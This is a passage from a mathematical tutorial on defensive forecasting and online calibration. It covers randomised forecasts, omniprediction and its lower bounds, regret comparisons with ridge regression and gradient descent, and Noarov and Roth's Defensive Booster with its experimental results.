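2. If $S_t^*$ is positive at both 0 and 1, announce 1. If it is negative at both, announce 0.
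3. Otherwise, if the kernel is continuous in the forecast, find an approximate root by bisection and announce it.
4. If the kernel isn't continuous, bisect until the two ends of the interval are at most $1/(10\,t^3 B_t)$ apart, where $B_t$ is the largest value of $k$ at two identical points so far. Then draw one of the two ends with the weights above.

Bisection keeps one endpoint where $S_t^*$ has the same sign as at 0 and another where it has the same sign as at 1, so it converges to either a root or a jump. The tolerance is small because $S_t^*$ can be as large as about $tB_t$. In round 10,000 with $B_t = 1$, the search needs 44 halvings, whereas 14 were enough for a tolerance of 0.01 with continuous features.

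For every test function $f$ in the kernel's space, the algorithm guarantees

$$\left|\sum_{t=1}^T \mathbb{E}\big[r_t\, f(x_t, p_t)\big]\right| \le \lVert f\rVert\,\sqrt{1 + \sum_{t=1}^T \mathbb{E}\big[p_t(1-p_t)\,k\big((x_t,p_t),(x_t,p_t)\big)\big]} .$$

This is the K29\* bound with an expectation over the draws and an extra 1 under the root. The proof uses the same induction. In round $t$ the expected cross term is at most $tB_t \cdot 1/(10\,t^3B_t) = 1/(10\,t^2)$. Twice the sum of these terms over all rounds is less than 0.33, which the extra 1 covers.

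Tests that jump can have much better guarantees than steep continuous ones. In the section on the feature map, a continuous test for forecasts between 0.65 and 0.75 had a K29\* bound of 577 after 10,000 rounds. If the forecaster instead divides the interval from 0 to 1 into bins, one of which runs from 0.65 to 0.75, and uses one yes-or-no feature per bin, only one feature equals 1 at a time. Then $M = 1$, and the bound for every bin is $\sqrt{1 + 2{,}500} \approx 50$. If half of the forecasts fall in the bin from 0.65 to 0.75, their average residual is at most 0.01 in expectation, compared with 0.12 under the continuous test's bound.

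Summing the absolute errors over $N$ bins multiplies the bound by $\sqrt N$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. With ten bins, the total is at most about 158, or 0.016 per round. Narrower bins make the test stricter but raise this bound. If each forecast is rounded to the centre of its bin, the rounding adds at most $1/(2N)$ per round, and the best number of bins grows like $T^{1/3}$. The total error then grows like $T^{2/3}$, faster than the $\sqrt T$ of smooth calibration.

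The bound holds on average over the random draws, so a single run can exceed it. The proof bounds the expected squared length of the running sum, so by Markov's inequality, with probability at least 95 per cent, the running sum is no longer than $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ times the square root in the bound.

### What the opponent may know

The opponent may know the method, the whole past, the current round's context and the distribution from which the forecaster draws, but it must choose the outcome without seeing the draw. This hides very little from the opponent. In round 100 with $B_t = 1$, for example, the two possible forecasts differ by at most one ten-millionth. Dwork and colleagues suggest thinking of an opponent who knows the forecast up to a small rounding error.

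Only the draw between two points remains hidden, but this still matters when forecasts influence outcomes. The professional network in the main application, for example, may use its forecast to recommend a connection. The theorem allows the outcome to depend on the distribution in any way. But if the network recommends a connection exactly when the drawn forecast is at least 0.5, and the test functions also jump at 0.5, then the outcome depends on which of the two points was drawn and the theorem no longer applies. The network could avoid this by basing its recommendation on the mean of the distribution.

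### A learner that searches for the worst test

A finite list of unrelated tests can make feature vectors long and the bound loose. The reduction of Farina and Perdomo, which appeared earlier as a game over weight vectors, handles such lists and also covers forecasts with jumps. It works for any class $\mathcal{H}$ of test functions $h(x, p)$ and any learner with low regret over that class. In each round:

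1. The learner picks a test function $h_t$ from $\mathcal{H}$.
2. The forecaster finds a distribution $D_t$ over forecasts such that, for every possible outcome $y$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{p\sim D_t}\big[(y - p)\,h_t(x_t, p)\big] \le \varepsilon_t .$$

3. The forecaster draws $p_t$ from $D_t$, and the outcome $y_t$ becomes known.
4. The learner receives the reward $u_t(h_t)$, where $u_t(h) = \mathbb{E}_{p\sim D_t}[(y_t - p)\,h(x_t, p)]$, and also learns what every other test would have earned.

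The condition in step 2 is an *expected variational inequality* (EVI). It requires the defensive condition to hold on average over the draw, within a small tolerance. For yes-or-no events, the three-step search and the two-point draw together solve it.

A test earns a high reward when it exposes a persistent error, so the learner moves towards the most damaging tests. The guarantee follows as it did for weight vectors. Step 2 makes $u_t(h_t) \le \varepsilon_t$ in every round, and the definition of the learner's regret gives, for every $h$ in the class,

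$$\sum_{t=1}^T u_t(h) = \Big(\sum_{t=1}^T u_t(h) - \sum_{t=1}^T u_t(h_t)\Big) + \sum_{t=1}^T u_t(h_t) \le \text{Regret}_T(h) + \sum_{t=1}^T \varepsilon_t .$$

The left-hand side is the expected correlation between the residuals and the test $h$. If the class also contains $-h$, the bound holds for the absolute value. With tolerances of $1/t^2$, the last sum never exceeds 1.65, so the learner's regret accounts for nearly all of the error.

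K29, as described earlier, is the case of linear combinations of the features with follow-the-regularised-leader as the learner. When forecasts are random, this version of K29 adds the average of $r_t\,\Phi(x_t, p)$ over $p \sim D_t$ to the running sum, whereas Any Kernel adds the value at the forecast it drew.

For a list of $n$ tests with values between −1 and 1, the standard learner is Hedge, which weights each test by the exponential of its past reward. Its regret is at most $\sqrt{2T\ln n}$, which is $3.9\sqrt T$ for 1,000 tests and their negatives ($n = 2{,}000$). The feature method's bound is $32\sqrt T$. The second-guessing experts of the previous section achieved $1.95\sqrt T$, but only for continuous tests.

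Hedge gives the same bound to every test, including one that is rarely active. Farina and Perdomo therefore also use a learner whose regret to each test depends on that test's own rewards. The error in a bin with $n$ forecasts is then at most of order $\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors. For a bin with 100 of 10,000 forecasts, this bound is of order 10, while a uniform bound would be of order 100.

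With the delay-tolerant learners mentioned earlier, the error grows like $\sqrt{T + \sum_t d_t}$, where $d_t$ is the number of rounds until the outcome of round $t$ arrives. If every outcome takes seven rounds to arrive instead of one, this expression doubles.

The error is larger when the forecaster doesn't see every outcome. A lender, for example, learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Farina and Perdomo let the lender override its forecast with a small probability $\gamma$ and grant the loan anyway. The learner uses only the outcomes from these rounds and multiplies their rewards by $1/\gamma$ to compensate for the rounds it leaves out. With the best $\gamma$, the error is of order $T^{3/4}$ instead of $\sqrt T$. After 10,000 rounds, $T^{3/4}$ is 1,000 and $\sqrt T$ is 100. The guarantee also requires a weaker opponent, who fixes each outcome before the forecaster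 chooses a distribution.

Farina and Perdomo show that solving these inequalities is unavoidable, because any forecaster that keeps its errors small for every test in $\mathcal{H}$ can be used to solve them. For one test $h$ and one context $x$, one can run the forecaster with $x$ in every round, always choosing the worst outcome for its current distribution. Its average error still tends to zero, so a mixture of the distributions it announced solves the inequality.

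### Outcomes with more than two values

When the outcome is a vector, such as the rainfall in several places, the forecast and the value of a test function are vectors too. The forecaster has to satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{p\sim D}\big[\langle S(p),\, z - p\rangle\big] \le \varepsilon \quad\text{for every possible outcome } z .$$

If $S$ is continuous, a single forecast $p$ meets this condition with $\varepsilon = 0$, but finding it can be as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. Drawing the forecast from a distribution removes this difficulty, even when $S$ is discontinuous.

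*Defensive Generation* describes a simple way to find such a distribution. Within a single round, a low-regret learner proposes points $p_1, \dots, p_K$ one after another, and the reward for a point $z$ at step $k$ is $\langle S(p_k), z\rangle$. Low regret means that the average of $\langle S(p_k), z - p_k\rangle$ over the $K$ steps is small for every $z$, which is the inequality needed for a forecaster who picks one of the $K$ points uniformly at random.

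This method takes a number of steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, while a newer method based on the ellipsoid algorithm takes a number proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Farina and Perdomo used the newer method in an existing forecasting algorithm with tolerance $1/t$, which reduced the algorithm's running time over $T$ rounds from at least order $T^3$ to nearly order $T$.

The error bound still grows like $\sqrt T$ for vector outcomes. For outcomes with infinitely many possible values, *Defensive Generation* forecasts a list of statistics and then constructs a probability distribution with those statistics. In one example, the forecaster predicts the rainfall in all 50 US states together, using the expected rainfall in each state and the expected product of the rainfall in each pair of states. A distribution over 51 rainfall patterns is enough to match these statistics. The resulting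 forecasts reproduce correlations such as the tendency of storms to hit Massachusetts and Rhode Island on the same day.

The guarantee is loose in this example. Rainfall is measured in units that keep the length of the 50-state vector at most 1, so if rain falls evenly, a typical product of two states' rainfall is about 0.02. With contexts and test weights of length 1, the bound on the average error of such a product after 10,000 days (about 27 years) is 0.069, more than three times the typical product.

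### One forecast for many users

The hiker is one of many people who might use the same forecast, each with a different loss. *Omniprediction*, a term Gopalan and colleagues introduced in 2022, means issuing forecasts that give every user small regret against every comparator in the class. Each user treats the forecast as the true probability and takes the action that minimises their own expected loss.

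| User | Action for forecast $p$ | Action at $p = 0.3$ | Where the action jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meteorologist with a Brier score | announce $p$ | 0.3 | nowhere |
| Umbrella seller from the earlier example | order $p/2$ | 0.15 | nowhere |
| Cautious hiker | pack a coat if $p \ge 0.2$ | coat | at 0.2 |
| Carefree hiker | pack a coat if $p \ge 0.5$ | no coat | at 0.5 |

This is useful when the forecaster doesn't know the loss in advance. Dwork and colleagues mention a platform that has to fix its forecasting system before an experiment determines which of several losses to use. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (Hu, Tian and Yang, 2026) gives the example of losses that depend on a market price that isn't known yet.

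By the regret identity, a user's loss in one round exceeds that of a comparator $q$ by at most $r_t\,[\Delta(\pi(p_t)) - \Delta(q(x_t))]$, where $\Delta$ is the user's exposure to rain and $\pi$ is the user's best action. The bracketed term is a test function, one for each pair of a loss and a comparator, and the forecaster needs $r_t$ to have a small correlation with all of them. Omniprediction generally needs randomised forecasts because these test functions jump wherever $\pi$ does.

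For finite lists of losses and comparators, the reduction with Hedge is enough. For example, 20 losses with values between 0 and 1 and ten comparators give 200 tests with values between −2 and 2. The regret is then at most $2\sqrt{2T\ln 200} \approx 6.5\sqrt T$ for every user at once, or 0.065 per round after 10,000 rounds. Dwork and colleagues use kernels to extend the $\sqrt T$ rate to infinite comparator classes, such as all shallow regression trees, and to some infinite families of losses.

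### Why no forecaster can serve every proper loss

Liu and colleagues proved that no forecaster can guarantee sublinear expected regret for every proper loss with values between 0 and 1. For any forecaster, there is such a loss and a sequence on which the expected regret is at least $T/12$, even if the class contains only two comparators, $q(x) = x$ and $q(x) = x + \tfrac14$.

The hard losses are those of hikers deciding whether to pack a coat. A hiker with threshold $v$ loses $v$ for carrying a coat on a dry day and $1 - v$ for having no coat on a wet one, so packing a coat is best when the chance of rain is at least $v$. The proof uses two possible hikers, one with a threshold $a$ between 1/3 and 5/12 and the other with a threshold about 1/4 higher.

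A fair coin determines each outcome. The context $x_t$ is the midpoint of the current interval, which starts as $[1/3, 5/12]$. After a wet day the opponent keeps the lower half of the interval, and after a dry day the upper half. Any threshold $a$ inside the final interval is below $x_t$ on every wet day and above it on every dry day. Under the comparator $q(x) = x$, the first hiker therefore packs a coat on exactly the wet days and has zero loss. The same is true of the second hiker under the comparator $q(x) = x + \tfrac14$.

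The forecaster can announce only one number. If it announces $x_t$, the second hiker goes without a coat on every wet day. If it announces $x_t + \tfrac14$, the first hiker carries a coat on every dry day. Always announcing 0.5 causes both problems. Liu and colleagues show that the two hikers' expected losses add up to at least 1/6 per round for any forecast, so one of them loses at least 1/12 per round on average, while one of the comparators would have lost nothing.

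Like the earlier opponent who controlled the contexts, this one needs extreme precision, and by round 20 the interval is narrower than a ten-millionth. The result also depends on comparators that can use this precision. If their forecasts are limited to $G$ values, an earlier method by Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim has regret of order $\sqrt{T\log(|\mathcal Q|\,G)}$ for all bounded proper losses at once, up to logarithms in $T$. For forecasts in whole percentages, $G$ is 101. If the comparators are constants and there is no context, regret of order $\sqrt T$ is also possible.

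### All mixable proper losses

The single hiker's loss jumps, so it is not mixable. Liu and colleagues prove that one forecaster can keep the regret for every mixable proper loss at order $T^{1/3}(\ln|\mathcal Q|)^{2/3}$ at once, up to factors of $\log T$, and that no forecaster can lower the exponent 1/3 on $T$.

The proof writes each loss as a mixture of hikers' losses. Let $\lambda_v(p, y)$ be the loss of the hiker with threshold $v$ who relies on the forecast $p$. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on the forecast, every mixable proper loss has the form

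$$\ell(p, y) = \int_0^1 w(v)\,\lambda_v(p, y)\,dv, \qquad w(v) \ge 0 .$$

The Brier score has $w(v) = 2$, so it weights all hikers equally. The log loss has $w(v) = 1/(v(1-v))$, which gives much more weight to hikers with thresholds near 0 or 1. A proper loss of this form is mixable with learning rate $\beta$ exactly when $w(v) \le 1/(\beta v(1-v))$.

The forecaster treats each pair of a comparator and a threshold as an expert and spreads exponential weights over all thresholds between 0 and 1. For losses whose weights $w$ are bounded by a constant, the learner's regret at learning rate $\eta$ starts with a term proportional to $(\ln|\mathcal Q|)/\eta$. Each round then adds at most $\eta$ for every hiker whose threshold lies between the forecast $p$ and the comparator's forecast $q$, because the other hikers act the same under both forecasts. This bound alone would give regret of order $\sqrt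 T$.

The properness gain cancels most of the cost. If the threshold $v$ lies between $p$ and $q$, the comparator's advice is worse for that hiker by $|v - p|$ in expectation under $p$. This covers the cost of $\eta$ for every threshold further than $\eta$ from the forecast. Only the hikers within $\eta$ of $p$ leave a shortfall, and none of them leaves more than $\eta$, so the shortfall per round is of order $\eta^2$. The total,

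$$\frac{\ln|\mathcal Q|}{\eta} + T\eta^2 ,$$

is of order $T^{1/3}(\ln|\mathcal Q|)^{2/3}$ when $\eta = (\ln|\mathcal Q|/T)^{1/3}$.

For losses like the log loss, Liu and colleagues initially put more weight on extreme thresholds and replace the squared residual in the learner's cost with $p(1-p)$, which shrinks near 0 and 1. The algorithm needs no randomisation because averaging over a continuum of thresholds smooths out the individual jumps, so the error function has a root.

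The lower bound uses chance fluctuations. The opponent divides the game into $K$ phases of $n = T/K$ rounds and gives each phase a different chance of rain between 0.45 and 0.55. In each phase, one comparator forecasts $1/(100\sqrt n)$ above the true chance and the other forecasts $1/(100\sqrt n)$ below it. The number of wet days in each phase differs from its expected value by order $\sqrt n$, so one of the comparators benefits by a constant amount.

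After seeing the outcomes, the opponent considers two losses. One puts its weight $w$ on thresholds around the true chances of the phases with too many wet days, and the other on those of the remaining phases. In the phases where they have weight, the first loss favours the higher comparator and the second favours the lower one. But the two losses add up to the same proper loss whatever the outcomes, so no forecaster can expect a smaller total than one who announces the true chances. The two regrets therefore add up to a constant times $K$. The ranges of thresholds must not overlap, which limits $K$ to order $T^{1/3}$.

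The constant in this lower bound is tiny. For losses that change at most twice as fast as the forecast, as the Brier score does, the proof shows only that the regret can be forced to at least 0.2 after a million rounds. The bound establishes how fast the regret must grow but gives little indication of its size in practice.

### Finite and infinite families compared

The next table gives the order of the regret for ten comparators, omitting constants and factors of $\log T$. The last row is a lower bound.

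| Losses to serve at once | Order of the regret | $T$ = 10,000 | $T$ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mixable proper losses | $\ln(2\lvert\mathcal Q\rvert)$ | 3 | 3 |
| All mixable proper losses | $T^{1/3}(\ln\lvert\mathcal Q\rvert)^{2/3}$ | 38 | 174 |
| All losses with slope at most 1 | $\sqrt{T\ln\lvert\mathcal Q\rvert}$ | 152 | 1,517 |
| 20 bounded losses | $\sqrt{T\ln(20\lvert\mathcal Q\rvert)}$ | 230 | 2,302 |
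| All bounded proper losses | at least $T/12$ | 833 | 83,333 |

The first row is the result for expert evaluators from the previous section, and the third row also covers improper losses. Liu and colleagues also construct a single forecaster that simultaneously achieves every rate except the one in the last row. It keeps three sets of exponential weights, one for a finite list of mixable losses, one for all mixable losses and one for a finite list of bounded losses. Its forecasts keep the combined total of the three sets from growing by more than a constant factor.

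Covering the larger families adds little to the regret bounds for the Brier score and the log loss. With ten comparators, the proof gives bounds of about 3.0 and 6.1, compared with 1.5 and 3.0 for expert evaluators. This forecaster must randomise, however, because the bounded losses may be discontinuous.

Infinite families of losses are much harder to handle when there are more than two outcome classes. For $k$ classes, the method of Hu and colleagues needs about $\varepsilon^{-(k+1)}$ rounds to bring the average regret down to $\varepsilon$ for a broad family of losses that includes the Brier score and the log loss. Ignoring constants, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ requires 10,000 rounds for three classes, a million for five and 100 billion for ten.

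The exponent comes from their use of calibrated forecasts. A grid of probability forecasts for $k$ classes with spacing $\varepsilon$ has $N \approx \varepsilon^{-(k-1)}$ points. As with the bins above, the total calibration error over these points is of order $\sqrt{NT}$, which falls below $\varepsilon T$ only once $T$ exceeds $N/\varepsilon^2$. Hu and colleagues cite a lower bound showing that any method that relies on calibration in this way needs a number of rounds exponential in $k$.

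Finite lists of bounded losses and comparators avoid the problem. For any such lists, the reduction of Farina and Perdomo has regret of order $\sqrt{T\log(|\mathcal L|\,|\mathcal Q|)}$, where $|\mathcal L|$ is the number of losses. The number of classes affects only the running time.

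## Regret rates and measured performance beside other methods

The regret bounds for features and kernels grow like $\sqrt T$, while the bound for a list of experts under the Brier score stays constant. For linear rules, the best possible rate ranges from $\log T$ to $\sqrt T$, depending on the number of features.

### When a square root is the best possible rate

Take the linear rules $q_t = \tfrac12 + \langle w, z_t\rangle$, with context features $z_t$ of length at most $B$ and weights of length at most $W$. A suitable choice of features for K29\* is $\big(z_t,\ 2B(p - \tfrac12)\big)$. With these, each term in its bound on the running sum is at most

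$$p(1-p)\,B^2\big(1 + 4(p - \tfrac12)^2\big) = \tfrac{B^2}{4}\big(1 - 16(p-\tfrac12)^4\big) \le \tfrac{B^2}{4},$$

so the usual proof gives

$$\text{Regret}_T \le \sqrt{\tfrac14 + W^2B^2}\;\sqrt T .$$

This is a little sharper than halving the earlier bound of $(1 + 2WB)\sqrt T$, and it requires no guess at $W$.

An opponent can force almost as much regret. In round $t$ the features are all zero except the $t$-th, which equals $B$, and it rains exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. The forecaster then loses at least $T/4$ in total. In hindsight, consider the rule whose weight is $W/\sqrt T$ for each wet day and $-W/\sqrt T$ for each dry day. Its weight vector has length $W$, and each of its forecasts lies on the correct side of 0.5 by $WB/\sqrt T$. Subtracting its loss gives a regret of at least

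$$WB\sqrt T - W^2B^2 .$$

For $W = B = 1$ and 10,000 rounds, the opponent forces a regret of 99, and the regret of K29\* never exceeds 112. Vovk's lower bound for kernel spaces, from the section on the comparator class, has the same form once one rescales the outcomes. Vovk's bound is a version of an earlier theorem by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues.

### Logarithmic regret with few features

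The opponent above uses a new feature every day. If there are only $d$ features and $d$ is much smaller than $T$, a different algorithm has far lower regret. It carries the names of Vovk, Katy Azoury and Manfred Warmuth, and it forecasts

$$p_t = \tfrac12 + z_t^\top A_t^{-1}\sum_{s<t}(y_s - \tfrac12)\,z_s, \qquad A_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s\le t} z_s z_s^\top .$$

This is online ridge regression with one change: the matrix $A_t$ already includes today's context, which pulls the forecast towards 0.5. The number $\lambda > 0$ sets the penalty on large weights. The regret is at most

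$$\lambda W^2 + \tfrac14\sum_{t=1}^T z_t^\top A_t^{-1} z_t \;\le\; \lambda W^2 + \tfrac d4\ln\!\Big(1 + \frac{TB^2}{\lambda d}\Big).$$

The logarithm is easiest to see with a single feature that always equals 1. Each term of the sum is then $1/(\lambda + t)$, because one more outcome can move an average of $t$ outcomes by only about $1/t$. These terms add up to roughly $\ln T$.

Every forecaster's worst-case regret grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds, even when the only comparators are constants. Suppose a rain probability $\theta$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each day is wet with that probability. The best possible forecast in round $t$ has an expected squared distance of $1/(6(t+1))$ from $\theta$. Over 10,000 rounds these distances sum to 1.46, so every forecaster has at least that much regret on some sequence. The algorithm's regret bound against constants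 is about 3.

The next table gives bounds for $W = B = 1$ and 10,000 rounds. The third column uses the $\lambda$ that minimizes the bound, and this value depends on $W$ and $T$.

| Number of features $d$ | Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth, $\lambda = 1$ | Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth, best $\lambda$ | K29\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 112 |
| 10 | 18 | 17 | 112 |
| 100 | 116 | 65 | 112 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 95 | 112 |

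With a well-chosen $\lambda$, the regression algorithm has the better bound at every $d$, and as $d$ grows its bound approaches $WB\sqrt T$, the leading term of the lower bound. Vovk avoids choosing $\lambda$ by using the Aggregating Algorithm to average over linear rules, and gets the same leading constant. When outcomes lie between −1 and 1, $c = 1$ and the rule has norm 1, his bound on the regret after 100 rounds is 24.7, and an opponent can force a regret of 19.

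The gap between the methods also appears in actual regret. On the alternating sequence from the section on the regret proof, K29's regret reaches about 125 after 10,000 rounds. In exchange, its running sums stay small. On Foster and Kakade's half-dry, half-wet sequence of the same length, ridge regression's residuals add up to about 3,500, while K29's sum stays below 142.

The square root in the regret bound comes from controlling the squared length of the running sum, and other defensive forecasters avoid it. The regression algorithm is the Aggregating Algorithm with a bell-shaped distribution of starting shares over all weight vectors. As with a finite list of experts, a defensive forecaster that controls the corresponding sum of exponentials has the same logarithmic regret bound as this algorithm.

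### Online gradient descent

The standard cheap method for linear rules is online gradient descent. It starts from weights $w_1 = 0$, forecasts $p_t = \tfrac12 + \langle w_t, z_t\rangle$ and, after each outcome, moves the weights a small step in the direction that would have reduced the loss:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha\, r_t z_t .$$

The weights are therefore $\alpha$ times the running sum $a_t = \sum_{s<t} r_s z_s$, which K29 also stores. With the features $\big(z, c(p - \tfrac12)\big)$, K29 stores one more number, $b_t = \sum_{s<t} r_s(p_s - \tfrac12)$, and its error function is $S_t(p) = \langle a_t, z_t\rangle + c^2b_t(p - \tfrac12)$. Solving $S_t(p) = 0$ for $p$ gives the comparison in the next table.

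| | Online gradient descent | K29 with linear features |
|---|---|---|
| Stores | $a_t$ | $a_t$ and $b_t$ |
| Forecast | $\tfrac12 + \alpha\,\langle a_t, z_t\rangle$ | $\tfrac12 + \frac{1}{c^2\lvert b_t\rvert}\langle a_t, z_t\rangle$, cut off at 0 and 1, if $b_t < 0$; otherwise 0 or 1 |
| After the outcome | adds $r_tz_t$ to $a_t$ | adds $r_tz_t$ to $a_t$ and $r_t(p_t - \tfrac12)$ to $b_t$ |
| Needs tuning | step size $\alpha$ | scale $c$ |

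Perdomo and Recht write that they do not know how to derive gradient descent from defensive forecasting, though they find the two close in spirit. With linear features, the methods differ only in that K29 replaces gradient descent's fixed step size $\alpha$ with $1/(c^2|b_t|)$, which shrinks when past forecasts were too far from 0.5. Since $|b_t|$ grows at most like $\sqrt t$, this factor is at least of order $1/\sqrt t$, the usual order for $\alpha$.

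The regret bound for gradient descent follows from the squared distance between $w_t$ and the comparator's weights $w$. One update changes it by

$$\lVert w_{t+1} - w\rVert^2 - \lVert w_t - w\rVert^2 = -2\alpha\, r_t(q_t - p_t) + \alpha^2r_t^2\lVert z_t\rVert^2 .$$

By the Brier identity, $2r_t(q_t - p_t)$ is at least the forecaster's loss minus the comparator's. Summing over all rounds gives, with $L$ and $L^*$ for the two total losses,

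$$(1 - \alpha B^2)\,L \le L^* + \frac{W^2}{\alpha} .$$

(The tutorial's version of this bound is for half the squared loss and assumes that no residual exceeds $WB$.)

Suppose $W = B = 1$ and the comparator loses 2,500 over 10,000 rounds. The best step size is then about 0.02, and the regret is at most 102, slightly better than the bound for K29\*. The bound rises to 289 with a step size of 0.1 and to 261 with 0.004. Choosing the step size well requires knowing roughly how large the comparator's weights and loss will be. Vovk quotes a bound by Auer and colleagues for a version that requires only a limit on the weights. Its leading constant is about 5.7, compared with 2 for the tuned version.

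Gradient descent also controls the correlation between residuals and forecasts, but only on one side. Expanding $\lVert w_{t+1}\rVert^2$ in the same way shows that

$$\sum_{t=1}^T r_t(p_t - \tfrac12) \ge -\tfrac12\,\alpha B^2L ,$$

which is −25 or more in the example if $L$ is about 2,500. Forecasts that are consistently too extreme would make this sum very negative, so gradient descent rules them out. Forecasts that are too timid remain possible. Suppose there are 200 kinds of morning, each with its own indicator feature, each occurring 50 times and always followed by the same weather. With $\alpha = 0.02$, the forecast for each kind drifts slowly from 0.5 towards the right answer, and the sum reaches 494. K29 with $c = 1$ keeps the same sum between −112 and 112.

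The next table compares the methods. In the first three rows the comparators are linear rules with $d$ features.

| Method | Order of the regret | Effect of more features | Work per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| K29 or K29\* | $WB\sqrt T$, for large $WB$ | only through $W$ and $B$ | order $d$ |
| Online gradient descent, tuned | $WB\sqrt T$ | only through $W$ and $B$ | order $d$ |
| Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth, fixed $\lambda$ | $d\ln T$ | proportional to $d$ | order $d^2$ |
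| K29 with a general kernel | $\sqrt T$ | through the kernel's size and the comparator's norm | $t - 1$ kernel evaluations per halving |
| Sum of exponentials, $N$ experts | $\ln N$ | none | order $N$ |

With 1,000 features, a round of the regression algorithm takes on the order of a million multiplications, compared with a few thousand for gradient descent or K29. (The reference page *K 29* uses that name for the version with the pull towards 0.5, which was at first K29\*.)

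### The Defensive Booster

All these methods need a list of features or a kernel. In August 2026 Noarov and Roth published a defensive forecaster, the Defensive Booster, that instead needs a learning algorithm for a class $\mathcal H$ of simple rules. Each rule $h$ maps a context to a number between −1 and 1, which stands for the forecast $(1 + h(x))/2$. The rules are *weak*, meaning each may be only slightly better than guessing. *Boosting* combines weak rules into an accurate one. To do this, earlier online methods ran about a hundred copies of the learner side by side.

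The Defensive Booster runs a single copy of the weak learner and keeps two numbers between −1 and 1, which it updates by gradient steps. The number $\theta_t$ tracks whether the residuals correlate with the forecasts, and $\lambda_t$ divides the weight between this test and the weak learner's. Each round goes as follows, where $\mu = 2p - 1$ is the forecast rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.

1. The weak learner sees $x_t$ and proposes $\hat h_t$, its current guess at the rule that would best predict the residual.
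2. The booster forms the error function
$$F_t(\mu) = \tfrac{1 + \lambda_t}{2}\,\hat h_t + \tfrac{1 - \lambda_t}{2}\,\theta_t\,\mu .$$
3. It announces a root of $F_t$, or 1 if $F_t$ is positive everywhere and −1 if it is negative everywhere, converted back to a probability.
4. After the outcome, it passes the residual to the weak learner and updates $\theta_t$ and $\lambda_t$.

For example, let $\hat h_t = 0.3$, $\lambda_t = 0$ and $\theta_t = -0.8$. Then $F_t(\mu) = 0.15 - 0.4\mu$, the root is 0.375, and the forecast is 0.69. Since $F_t$ is a straight line, finding the root takes one division. The rule accepts any root, and the result can look odd. With $\theta_t = 0.8$ instead, the root is −0.375 and the forecast is 0.31, which is below 1/2 even though the weak learner's proposal is positive.

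The low regret of the three learners keeps both correlations small, as in Farina and Perdomo's reduction. Noarov and Roth derive two guarantees from this.

### Competing with combinations of weak rules

The first guarantee is a regret bound. The comparators are all sums $f = \sum_j \alpha_jh_j$ of weak rules whose weights satisfy $\sum_j|\alpha_j| \le \Lambda$, each converted to the forecast $(1 + f)/2$. If $\bar L$ is the booster's average Brier score and $\bar L_f$ the comparator's, then on every sequence

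$$\bar L \le \bar L_f + \frac{\Lambda A + 8}{\sqrt T}\sqrt{\bar L} + \frac{\Lambda A' + 16}{2T} .$$

The constants $A$ and $A'$ depend on the weak learner. For a finite class, $A$ grows like the square root of the logarithm of the number of rules, so the class can be very large without increasing $A$ much.

The constants in this bound are loose. With $\Lambda = 1$, $A = 8$ and an average score of 0.1, the middle term is 0.05 after 10,000 rounds, which is half the average score.

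### The weak-learning guarantee

The second guarantee holds only if, on every sizeable part of the data, some weak rule or its opposite does better than chance. To state this formally, let each round have a weight $u_t$ between 0 and 1, and let $\sigma_t$ be 1 on wet days and −1 on dry ones. The *edge* of a rule $h$ is $|\sum_t u_t\sigma_th(x_t)|/\sum_tu_t$. For a yes-or-no rule, an edge of 0.16 means that the rule or its opposite is wrong on 42 per cent of the rounds, by weight. The condition is that for every choice of weights with an average of at least $\rho$, some rule in $\mathcal H$ has an edge of at least $\gamma$.

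The proof applies the condition to the weights $u_t = |r_t|$, so that the rounds with the worst forecasts count most. Since $|r_t|\,\sigma_t = r_t$, the edge of $h$ under these weights is just the correlation between $h$ and the residuals. Let $\bar u$ be the average of $|r_t|$. If $\bar u \ge \rho$, the condition provides a rule with $|\sum_t r_th(x_t)| \ge \gamma T\bar u$. But the booster keeps every such sum below $A\sqrt{T\bar u} + A'/2$. Both can hold only if $\bar u$ is small, and solving for it gives

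$$\bar u \le \max\Big\{\rho,\ \frac{4A^2}{\gamma^2T},\ \frac{A'}{\gamma T}\Big\} .$$

The average Brier score is at most $\bar u$, so it satisfies the same bound. Rounding each forecast to 0 or 1 gives a classifier that errs in at most a fraction $2\bar u$ of rounds. If the errors stay high for a long time, the weights $|r_t|$ show the rounds on which all the weak rules fail.

Neither guarantee implies the other, because the Brier score depends on the size of a combined forecast while classification depends only on its sign. Suppose 100 yes-or-no rules are all right on half the rounds, while on the other half 58 are right and 42 are wrong, with the wrong ones changing from round to round. A majority vote is then always right. But the best weighted sum has to use nearly the same weights throughout, so its forecasts are too close to one half on the close rounds and slightly too extreme on the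 others. Its average Brier score cannot fall below 0.086. Conversely, if a third of the outcomes are coin flips, no rule has an edge on those rounds and the condition fails, yet a weighted sum may still forecast the remaining rounds well.

### Experiments on artificial data

Noarov and Roth compared the Defensive Booster with four online boosting methods that each run 100 weak learners. Online gradient boosting aims at a low Brier score, and the other three (Online BBM, AdaBoost.OL and OSBoost) aim at correct classification. A fifth method, the aggregator, runs all four, 400 learners in total, and averages their forecasts with weights that depend on past Brier scores. Two controls each run one learner without boosting. The settings for each method followed a single rule on all the data.

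The artificial streams have 3,000 rounds each. Scores are averages over 20 random runs, and lower is better. In *planted decoy*, one rule always has the right sign and the other 199 are random. *Binary aggregation* is the majority-vote construction above, with the useful rules mixed among their opposites. In the next two streams the outcome follows a noisy linear rule, and in the *random-label mixture* coin flips replace 35 per cent of the outcomes. In *random labels*, every outcome is a coin flip.

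| Stream | Online gradient boosting | Best of the three classification boosters | Aggregator | Defensive Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted decoy | 0.0390 | 0.0071 | 0.0069 | 0.0119 |
| Binary aggregation | 0.0338 | 0.0033 | 0.0025 | 0.0018 |
| Linear rule | 0.0960 | 0.0663 | 0.0653 | 0.0570 |
| Random-label mixture | 0.1933 | 0.2467 | 0.1937 | 0.1965 |
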